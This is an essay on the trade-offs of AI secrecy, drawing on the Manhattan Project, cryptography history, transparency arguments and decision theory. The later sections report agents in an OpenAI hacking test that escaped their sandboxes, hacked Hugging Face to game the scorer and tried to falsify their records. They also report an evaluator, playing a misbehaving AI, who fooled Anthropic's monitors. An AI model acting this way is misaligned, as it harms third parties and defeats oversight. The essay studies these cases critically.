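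The lack of new papers then became a clue to the secret research. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through the journals for new work on fission and found that British and American papers had stopped appearing. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) recounts that he concluded other countries were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to propose a Soviet one. The letter dates from April 1942, less than two years after Breit's committee began its work.

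The Soviet government already had better information. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, Soviet intelligence had heard of British and American interest in a bomb by September 1941, probably from a spy in the British government. Flyorov's inference was right, but it wasn't the first warning. He could draw it from physicists' silence because they had published freely until 1940. A company that has never published its training methods reveals much less by not publishing a new one.

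The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, kept its work secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. Federation of American Scientists' *Atom Bomb Espionage* quotes an official history on how hard the project's security agents worked. They posed as electricians and gamblers, and one spent over two years as a hotel clerk. They and the FBI did stop some spies elsewhere, but Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that they caught none at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Most of the spies were volunteers who believed in communism, and money played little part, so a company that only watches for bribes could miss people like them. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, cites this history in arguing against developing advanced AI in secret.)

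OSTI estimates that spying brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949, four years after the first American test, so perfect security might have extended the American monopoly to five years or a little more. Wellerstein is wary of estimating the time saved, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and redid the work themselves. Most of the labour also went into producing uranium and plutonium, which the spies' information sped up much less.

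After World War II, some scientists argued that the only real secret had been that an atomic bomb was possible, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. In Wellerstein's account, the better-informed generals saw secrecy as a way to make a rival spend more time and money on building a bomb, and never expected it to stop anyone permanently. By that standard, a secret that partly leaks can still be worth keeping. The US government took a similar approach in August 1945, when it published an outline of the project in the Smyth Report but kept the details secret.

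For years the Americans did not know how many of their atomic secrets spies had taken. They did not catch Klaus Fuchs, the most valuable of the Los Alamos spies, until 1950. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports on another, Oscar Seborer, whose role stayed hidden for 70 years. An AI company that has detected no theft of its methods can't conclude that none has occurred.

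### Two secrets in cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed this need by using a pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it. Browsers now use this method to protect payments and passwords.

James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed public-key cryptography in 1970, and Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out practical methods a few years later. Two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea in 1976. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that neither knew of the British work. The idea had stayed secret for about six years after Ellis proposed it. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997, as NSA's *Clifford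 Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* notes, and by then little remained secret except the history of the discovery.

GCHQ also saw fewer uses for the idea than outsiders did. The cryptographer Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that the British did not see it as a solution to the problem of distributing keys and never thought of digital signatures, which show who wrote a message. People securing military communications did not have the problems businesses had. A small group that keeps a discovery to itself may delay useful applications it would never have thought of.

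The other secret lasted much longer, at 16 years. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to break ciphers by comparing how small changes to a message change its encrypted form. They were designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and governments used for decades. According to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL, the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked IBM to keep the technique secret because it worked against many ciphers. IBM agreed. Biham and Shamir discovered the technique independently and made it public in 1990 in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*.

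The designers of DES had built in defences that protected its users. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version in minutes on a personal computer, but could beat trial and error only on versions with up to 15 rounds. Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team that designed DES, calculated in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that to use their method on the full cipher, an attacker would need to get DES to encrypt over a million gigabytes of text of the attacker's choosing.

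People who designed other ciphers in those 16 years had no such help and could not defend against an attack they had never heard of, while the NSA could presumably use it against their ciphers. IBM and the NSA protected the users of one system but left others exposed, so whether they succeeded depends on whose messages one wanted to protect.

This secret's lifespan is a poor guide to how long AI secrets will last. Few people outside governments studied ciphers in 1974, so independent discovery was slow. Many well-funded companies now work on the same AI problems, which should make independent discovery faster, and their use of AI in research should speed it up further.

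### Secrets about AI models

OpenAI kept the largest version of GPT-2 to itself for six months, until two students at Brown University released their own replication in August 2019. They could work from the model's design, which OpenAI had published, and from the smaller versions it had released. Shared knowledge of this kind raises the rate of independent discovery, even if the developer's weights never leak.

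While it delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI worked with outside researchers on possible misuse and built a detector for the model's text. It released the model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That may mean the fears were exaggerated, but the text was also not very good by later standards, and misuse is hard to detect because people who post machine-written propaganda don't label it. GPT-2 is better evidence of how quickly others can copy a model than of how dangerous an immediate release would have been.

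OpenAI's method for training its o1 model was a more valuable secret, but it lasted no longer. OpenAI released a preview of o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, in September 2024. It said that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and the training rewards the successful ones, and that performance improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. OpenAI withheld the details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

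In January 2025, four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper describing how it had trained the model. Every competent laboratory already knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and roughly where to look. DeepSeek may not have needed that hint, since other groups were already studying similar ideas, and it may have used a different method from OpenAI's. A rival can keep up by finding any method that works, so a particular method may stay secret long after it stops giving its owner an advantage.

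OpenAI said at the time that it had signs of distillation by DeepSeek. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

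All of these sources have an interest in the answer. American officials who want tighter controls have reason to stress copying, and people close to the Chinese companies have reason to stress the companies' own research. Whichever matters more, a developer that sells access to a model can't expect to keep the model's abilities to itself for long. It can slow distillation by watching for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, or by hiding the model's reasoning. Keeping the model for internal use would prevent customers from distilling it, but would also keep outsiders from examining it.

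The lag of open-weight models roughly shows how long an ability takes to reach everyone, including criminals. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind. If anyone can download a comparable model about four months after a frontier release, the rate in the simple model is 3 a year, and an ability has a 5% chance of staying exclusive for a whole year.

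That figure is too high for some abilities and too low for others. Developers of open-weight models work hardest on what customers want, such as programming, so a rare and dangerous skill might take longer to spread. Moonshot deliberately widened the gap in hacking by removing cyberattack material from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The lag is also measured from a model's release, and the company may have used the model internally for months by then. Comparisons of released models can therefore underestimate a company's lead over the public.

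### What a lead is for

Even a secret that lasts only a few months might matter a great deal. Bostrom was concerned with the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If developers publish their code and ideas, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader with rivals close behind may be unable to stop for safety work without losing its lead.

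Bostrom's example is a system that works but needs another six months of work before its developers can control it. With a year's lead, they can do this work and still be first. With a one-month lead, they may have to choose between releasing a system they can't control and letting a less careful team win. The same applies if the safe version performs worse, for example because it runs a hundred times slower. The more teams are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without the safeguards.

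At the invented rates of 1 and 0.5 a year, a secret has a 47% chance of lasting six months. But a rival that learns the secret also needs time to use it. If that takes three months, the secret has to last only three months for the leader to finish the safety work first, and the chance of that is 69%. A large advantage in chips would delay the rival further, and that advantage does not depend on secrecy.

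Sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good to Bostrom, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He thought sharing ordinary research could be harmless if advanced AI was still far off, because the ideas would spread anyway before the race became dangerous. Openness would also make it less likely that one small group would control the technology. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for the methods behind the most advanced systems, shortly before they become dangerous.

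But a company need not use its lead for safety. It can use the time to train a more powerful model, win customers or raise money, and its investors may expect it to. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024, before DeepSeek had released R1. OpenAI did invite safety researchers to test o3 before its release, so the two uses can overlap. But Bostrom's argument establishes only that a lead gives a company time to be careful, not that the company will use it that way.

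Secrecy can also waste a lead, because a company that can't see its rivals' progress may hurry even when it is a year ahead. Bostrom's argument works best if rivals can see roughly how far ahead or behind they are without learning each other's methods. That would require companies to be open about what their models can do.

The claim that secrecy gives time for safety work is much easier to believe when a company says what work it will do, how long the work will take, and what it will do if the secret gets out early. Anthropic and OpenAI come close to this with cryptography, since they plan to replace the vulnerable algorithms in their own systems within about seven months of their announcement. Nobody outside the companies knows how likely others are to find the same weaknesses, but at the rates of 1 and 0.5 a year, the secret would have a 42% chance of lasting seven months. Banks and hospitals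 that take longer to replace their systems would need it to last longer.

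## Estimating what outside scrutiny would be lost

A company that keeps a discovery secret for seven months gives defenders that time to prepare, but nobody outside the company can point out mistakes in its work during those months. This loss is hard to measure because nobody can count the mistakes outsiders would have found. Cryptographers have argued about the same problem for more than a century, and most now trust a published design more than a hidden one.

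### Why cryptographers trust published designs

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six principles for military ciphers. The best known, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret number or phrase that unlocks the messages. The mathematician Claude Shannon later expressed the same idea as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used."

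Many people have to know how a widely used cipher system works, so an enemy will probably learn it eventually from a captured machine or a talkative clerk. Replacing the whole system after a leak may take years, but an army can change its keys every day. A designer who needs only the key to be secret also has much less to protect.

Computer scientists use the phrase "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism, for relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding a well-built system makes it harder to attack, but they object to using secrecy as the main defence. Flaws exist whether or not anyone has published them, and a hidden design gives its owner a false sense of security. Publishing an attack also teaches other designers what to avoid.

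Outsiders could break the signature scheme HAWK before anyone relied on it because its designers had published it. But two rounds of expert review had missed the weakness, so public scrutiny doesn't guarantee that a design is sound.

Publishing a design also does little good unless competent people read it and someone fixes the flaws they find. PHP's source code was public, yet its developers took about two years to fix a flaw that an audit had flagged. Attackers may now also use AI to read the code. JBizNews' *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* reports a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, that capable models can search public code for weaknesses far faster than people can. Defenders can run the same search, but they also have to fix the weaknesses it finds.

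### Where AI differs from a cipher

The weights are the closest thing an AI model has to a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, since a developer could publish its method and keep only the weights secret. But a bank can replace a lost key almost at once, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen would have to train another model, and the thief could still run the old one.

Kerckhoffs was also trying to protect a system from attack, while many people worry that criminals will use AI to attack something else. Unlike knowing how a cipher works, knowing how to train a powerful model might give someone a weapon. Hall and colleagues see a limited parallel in encrypted messaging, which security researchers have overwhelmingly supported because the features that criminals use also protect dissidents and journalists. For an AI method, someone would have to show that the protection outweighs the harm from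 misuse.

Software developers can usually publish a program without publishing their customers' data. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may include private or copyrighted material, so outsiders can't learn much from the design alone. Hall and colleagues also point out that publishing the measures a developer uses to train or test a model makes them easier to game. They know of no good equivalent to this problem in computer security.

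AI flaws are also harder to fix. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but an unwanted behavior in a model may depend on millions of weights, and retraining can suppress the behavior without removing its cause. For this reason, the AI researcher Sam Marks has suggested that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security. People who study dangerous viruses are much more cautious than computer security researchers about publishing weaknesses that nobody can quickly repair.

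Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a poor argument for publishing AI methods, but the argument for letting outsiders look for mistakes still holds. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have had to cut parts of their findings.

### Too few people checking

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting group, believes secrecy would be most dangerous when companies build AI that matches the best human experts at every intellectual task. He made this argument in April 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically had a new ability for three to nine months before announcing it, and expected them to hide human-level AI for longer while using it to build even better systems.

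In that case, Kokotajlo argues, only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues calculated that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments about AI, with fewer calculations and more speculation.

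The people making these decisions would also want to conclude that the AI is safe, because they would have approved the safety methods themselves and a delay could make them lose the race. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford says that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Kokotajlo is most worried about an AI that hides its own faults, because a small group in a hurry could easily miss the signs, and missing them once might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

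Even if the AI did exactly what it was told, the few people giving it orders would have unprecedented power. Kokotajlo thinks they could use it to take over the government. He also describes a more ordinary temptation to ask the AI how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had made earlier.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make all this worse, because an announcement would prompt rivals to race harder and cut corners on safety. He now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying even if the American public doesn't, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did. If he is right, secrecy gains less time for safety work than Bostrom's argument suggests. But Kokotajlo says he is not confident in this judgement about how rivals behave, and he supports it with one historical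 comparison.

Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish what their best internal models can do and explain why they think the public is safe. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models, but he doesn't want companies to release their weights. He estimates that measures like these would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

The number of reviewers may matter less than whether they think alike. Suppose each reviewer of a safety plan has a 5% chance of spotting a dangerous flaw. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that everyone inside the company shares an assumption that hides the flaw from them but not from outsiders. The chance that 30 insiders all miss it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95³⁰, or 37%.

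| Reviewers | Chance that everyone misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| 30 insiders | 37% |
| 60 insiders | 24% |
| 300 insiders | 20% |
| 30 insiders and 30 outsiders | 8% |
| 30 insiders and 30 outsiders with poor access | 27% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why hiring more staff is a poor substitute for outside review. The company can't get the risk below 20%, however many insiders it adds. In the last row, the outsiders see so little that each has only a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and the company would do slightly better by hiring 30 more insiders.

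### Models that nobody outside has seen

Outsiders have the least access to models that companies use only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will use the most advanced future systems internally first. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, which summarises this work, adds that companies may never release some of them, because using them to speed up their own research could be worth more than selling them. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and training systems. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that a faulty internal model could pass subtle biases to the next generation of models.

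Charlotte Stix and Yoshua Bengio took the argument to a wider audience in October 2025 with *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, which calls companies' private development of AI a threat to society (Bengio and Stix, 2025). Bengio (2025) summed up their remedy as transparency and effective public oversight. He has since called for a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (Fortune, 2026).

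Nine months after that article, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They broke out of their isolated test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

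Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how slowly OpenAI found out about its agents' role in the attack. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. OpenAI had far more information than anyone else, but its monitoring failed, and Hugging Face announced the attack first.

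### What the investigators found, and what they could not see

OpenAI then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously thought only one or two agents were involved.

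The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Press reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, but within hours of making contact the agents had worked out how to generate any flag they needed. More reassuringly, Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that although the agents tried to falsify their records, they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

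Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They pointed out what was missing, and OpenAI invited them back to see more. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided about $400,000 of free use of its models for the analysis.

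The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a scope that left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away. There was too much text for them to read, so they relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had lied.

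OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. METR admits it was conscious that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its wording, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can therefore largely trust the investigation's findings about the agents' behaviour, but they can learn almost nothing from it about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

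### A survey of 16 employees

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its older tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around the model.

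In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The lowest option in the survey was "<50% chance", so employees who put the danger at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Anthropic contacted the five of 16 employees who had at first given a higher answer to clarify what they meant, but did not contact those whose answers were reassuring. METR warned that this could bias the results towards low risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it.

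METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes an error that a reader of the public report could not have found. Anthropic had written that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from its private correspondence with Anthropic and wrote a second version of its review in the expectation that Anthropic would correct the statement.

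METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The review didn't change the conclusion about this model, but it showed that Anthropic's method could have led to the same conclusion about a more dangerous one. METR also wouldn't have evidence from public use for a model that stays inside the company.

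### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face case, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most of these claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. Because the field lacks evidence, Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more of it and publish as much as they can. This demand is narrower than total research transparency because it covers evidence of risk and how companies manage it, not everything about how they build their models.

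Law and custom make it awkward for AI companies to share details with competitors privately, so their researchers read rivals' papers and risk reports to learn how other companies train and monitor models. Cotra says these documents are rarely detailed enough to copy from. Publication would also let outside scientists help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else but gain much less than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably accept more delay for safety.

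Cotra's other reason is that outsiders can't tell from a verdict alone whether the evaluators were thorough or too friendly to the company. If the evaluators also publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can check their reasoning. METR's review of the survey makes this fairly easy, because readers can see for themselves why an answer of "<50%" proves so little.

Cotra has an interest in the conclusion because she works for an organisation that does this kind of investigation, but she admits how far METR falls short of the ideal. The Hugging Face report described its methods but did not include the investigators' prompts or code.

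### What private checking can do

Defenders of secrecy can reply, often correctly, that insiders understand their systems best. METR needed OpenAI's staff to explain how they had assembled the data, and had to ask for anything it wanted to see. But as the invented example shows, poor access is as much a reason to improve outsiders' access as to do without outsiders. Inside knowledge also didn't help OpenAI notice the attack in time.

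Evaluators can also do a lot under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first report on sabotage by its models, and Anthropic revised the report several times as a result. METR (2026) also had the unredacted version of a later report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's account of the terms, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies decided which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

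A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks as an outside evaluator with nearly the access of an employee. Playing the part of a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. Publishing working instructions for beating the monitors would have been reckless, and Anthropic could fix the weakness without making them public.

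Private checking therefore restores much of the scrutiny lost to secrecy, but it depends on a few people the companies choose. It doesn't help competitors learn or let other scientists disagree. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that giving selected researchers and officials access could provide some of the benefits of releasing a model, but argues that wide use teaches people more about what it can do. It also acknowledges the objection that release increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, a risk it considers quite low for current models but possibly not for future ones.

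Some tests also lose their value once they are public. The Hugging Face agents concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI apparently never ran that check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it. A developer therefore has good reason to hide its current tests and monitors from the models they are meant to catch, but not to hide the results or the tests it no longer uses.

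### How to recognise real scrutiny

A company can truthfully say that outsiders have reviewed its work even if they saw very little. Readers can judge such a claim better if they know who chose the questions and what the reviewers were not allowed to examine. Hall and colleagues recommend that engineers state which threats a system does not protect against, and good reviewers likewise state what their conclusions do not cover. METR's list of what it left out of the Hugging Face investigation is more useful than a general assurance of independence.

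Who decides whether a review takes place also matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

Criticism is a good sign that a review is honest, especially if it leads the company to correct something. A favourable review can be just as honest, but readers need to be able to see how the evidence supports its conclusion. If reviewers mark where the company removed text and say whether it mattered, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

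Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the survey, and METR wants to end such vetoes in future. If companies can quietly block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will make them look safer than they are. But Anthropic let METR say publicly from the start that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

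## Deciding whether an uninformed public is a safer one

Publishing an honest review could do harm even if no attacker learned anything useful from it. Some defenders of secrecy worry that frightened people would panic or demand foolish laws, or that loud warnings would make a dangerous technology more attractive. In 1945, at the end of the atomic bomb project, the US government had to decide how much to tell its citizens.

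### What Americans learned about the bomb

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an account of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) describes it as part history and part elementary physics text, and mentions a copy that cost 35 cents.

Smyth (1945) argued in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* for publishing because citizens are ultimately responsible for national policy and "can discharge such responsibilities wisely only if they are informed". Smyth didn't expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb worked, so he wrote the report for engineers and scientists, who could explain to everyone else what such bombs might do.

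General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, decided how far this openness went. In a foreword reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *Smyth Report*, he wrote that military security prevented a full account. The public could have the administrative history and the basic science. Rocky Flats Facts, a website about a former nuclear weapons plant, notes that Groves also warned of severe penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who requested or released more.

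Readers could learn that the project had separated uranium by pumping a gas through porous barriers, but not how to make the barriers. The rules for the report also allowed facts that a small group of competent scientists could discover within a year in a college laboratory. Keeping those secret would have gained little time.

The government deliberately released Smyth's report too late for Americans to debate whether to build the bomb or use it. The US Department of Energy quotes a letter of September 1944 in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, argued that it would be essential to inform the public once the bomb had been used. Citizens could influence only what came next. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (March 1946) offered a plan for controlling the technology "solely as a basis for" discussion.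 Scientists also campaigned that year against giving the military too much control, and Congress handed atomic energy to a civilian commission. Smyth's report probably helped people follow these debates, though nobody can say how much it changed the outcome.

An equivalent for AI would explain roughly how developers train their models, what the models can do and what has gone wrong, without enough detail for a reader to reproduce the models. The public would again depend on experts to interpret it. Many of the people who best understand frontier models still work for the companies that sell them, whereas in 1945 many physicists had gone back to universities or soon would.

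### When more information can't hurt

Smyth assumed that informed people decide better. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved this for an ideal decision-maker acting alone, provided the information is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Good's decision-maker gives each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a value, then picks the act with the highest expected value, which is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Before choosing, the decision-maker can learn the result of some test and revise the probabilities accordingly. If P(*e*) is the probability of test result *e*, and EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected value of act *a* after that result, then

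Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

A decision-maker who sees the result before choosing an act can expect to do at least as well as one who must pick a single act for every possible result, because someone who has seen the result can always do what they would have done without it. They can expect to do better if at least one possible result would make a different act better.

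Suppose a government must permit or forbid a new technology that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Permitting it is worth +10 if it is safe and −50 if it is dangerous, while forbidding it is worth 0. If the government doesn't know whether the technology is safe, it does best to forbid it, because permitting it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average. If it knew, it would permit the technology only when it was safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

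Imperfect information helps too. If a test catches 90% of dangerous technologies but also fails 20% of safe ones, a government that permits whatever passes gains 6.4 from safe technologies and loses 1 from dangerous ones, for an average of 5.4. If the test caught only 30% of dangerous technologies, permitting whatever passes would be worth −0.6. An ideal government would ignore that test and forbid the technology anyway, so the test would do it no harm.

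### Where the theorem fails

Good's result is about averages, so an informed decision can still turn out badly. It also assumes that learning the facts costs nothing and doesn't change them. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". According to Wheeler, the standard reply is that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, as when someone who learns the end of a detective novel loses the pleasure of finding out. This reply saves the theorem but makes it less useful, because people who favour silence can argue that informing the public has similar hidden costs.

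Information can do harm when several people learn it and react to each other. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public news can leave everyone worse off by destroying their chance to insure one another. In a simple example, two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other none, but they don't know which. Both would rather be sure of 50, so they plan to sign an agreement to share. If someone publishes a perfect forecast before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. The forecast adds no grain, and it replaces each farmer's assured 50 sacks with an even chance of 100 or none.

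AI could create the same problem. Workers who don't know whose jobs it will replace might all support generous help for those who lose theirs. If a company published a reliable list of the occupations AI will replace, workers in other occupations might no longer want to pay for that help.

But this argument for silence is narrow, because news does the most harm when people can use it only to back out of sharing with each other. The forecast does no harm if the farmers sign an agreement to share before it comes out. If the unlucky farmer can use the forecast to plant a hardier crop that yields 60 sacks, even that farmer ends up with more than the 50 that sharing would have given. Workers who know their jobs are at risk can likewise retrain.

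The theorem can also fail because people reason badly. The government with the poor test would lose 0.6 on average if it trusted every pass, so it would have been better off without the test. If the developer repeated the test until the technology passed and published only that result, a trusting government would permit everything and be back at −2. Publishing less could prevent this error, but so could publishing more, including the failed tests and how often the test misses a danger. A company that tells the public nothing because people might misunderstand has to explain why publishing more wouldn't work.

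### Warnings that attract the wrong people

Good's theorem doesn't rule out attention hazards, because an enemy can also learn from public discussion. In Bostrom's account, an enemy has countless ways to do harm and can't investigate them all. If a society talks constantly about one of them, the enemy learns which one that society considers most promising, even if the underlying facts are available in any library.

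The best evidence comes from terrorism. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. These warnings gave al-Qaeda the ambition to start a programme, but it achieved little because the group lacked the skill to carry it out.

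Some people believe that warnings about AI helped start the race to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about the dangers of superintelligence long before most researchers took the subject seriously. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building human-level AI, helped the London laboratory DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, had publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence the year before the company began.

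Altman was there, so the claim deserves some weight. But it shows only that the warnings influenced who founded these companies. Google, Facebook and others were already hiring AI researchers for commercial reasons, and Google's own staff published the transformer design in 2017. Without the warnings, frontier AI might have arrived a few years later, or at about the same time from companies that worried less about safety. The warnings also helped create the field of AI safety research, and nobody has a good way to add up all these effects.

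The argument for keeping the public uninformed about AI is weaker now than it was in 2010. Drawing attention to a neglected technology can bring in money and talent, but governments and investors already know that advanced AI is powerful. An attention hazard is more likely today when the warning is narrow, like the announcement that AI had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. That is a reason to be careful about publicising particular methods of attack, but it doesn't justify hiding how often a developer's models disobey instructions, because criminals can exploit that problem without any public announcement.

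Silence can attract attention as well, as it attracted Flyorov's when physicists stopped publishing on fission.

### Whether people panic

Disaster researchers use "panic" to mean that people flee blindly, without regard for others or for their own best chance of survival. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli began studying it in the 1950s and found that it was rare. Lee Clarke reviewed later disasters in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and reached much the same view. On 11 September 2001, people mostly left the World Trade Center in good order, and about 99% of those below the floors the aircraft hit survived. In interviews, survivors of the 2005 bombings on London's transport network described strangers helping one another far more than pushing past.

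People are more likely to underreact to a warning than to panic. When fire broke out at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, an employee took the microphone and told the audience in the main showroom to leave, but some thought the announcement was part of the show. The fire killed 165 people. Softening a warning to avoid panic may make people even less likely to act.

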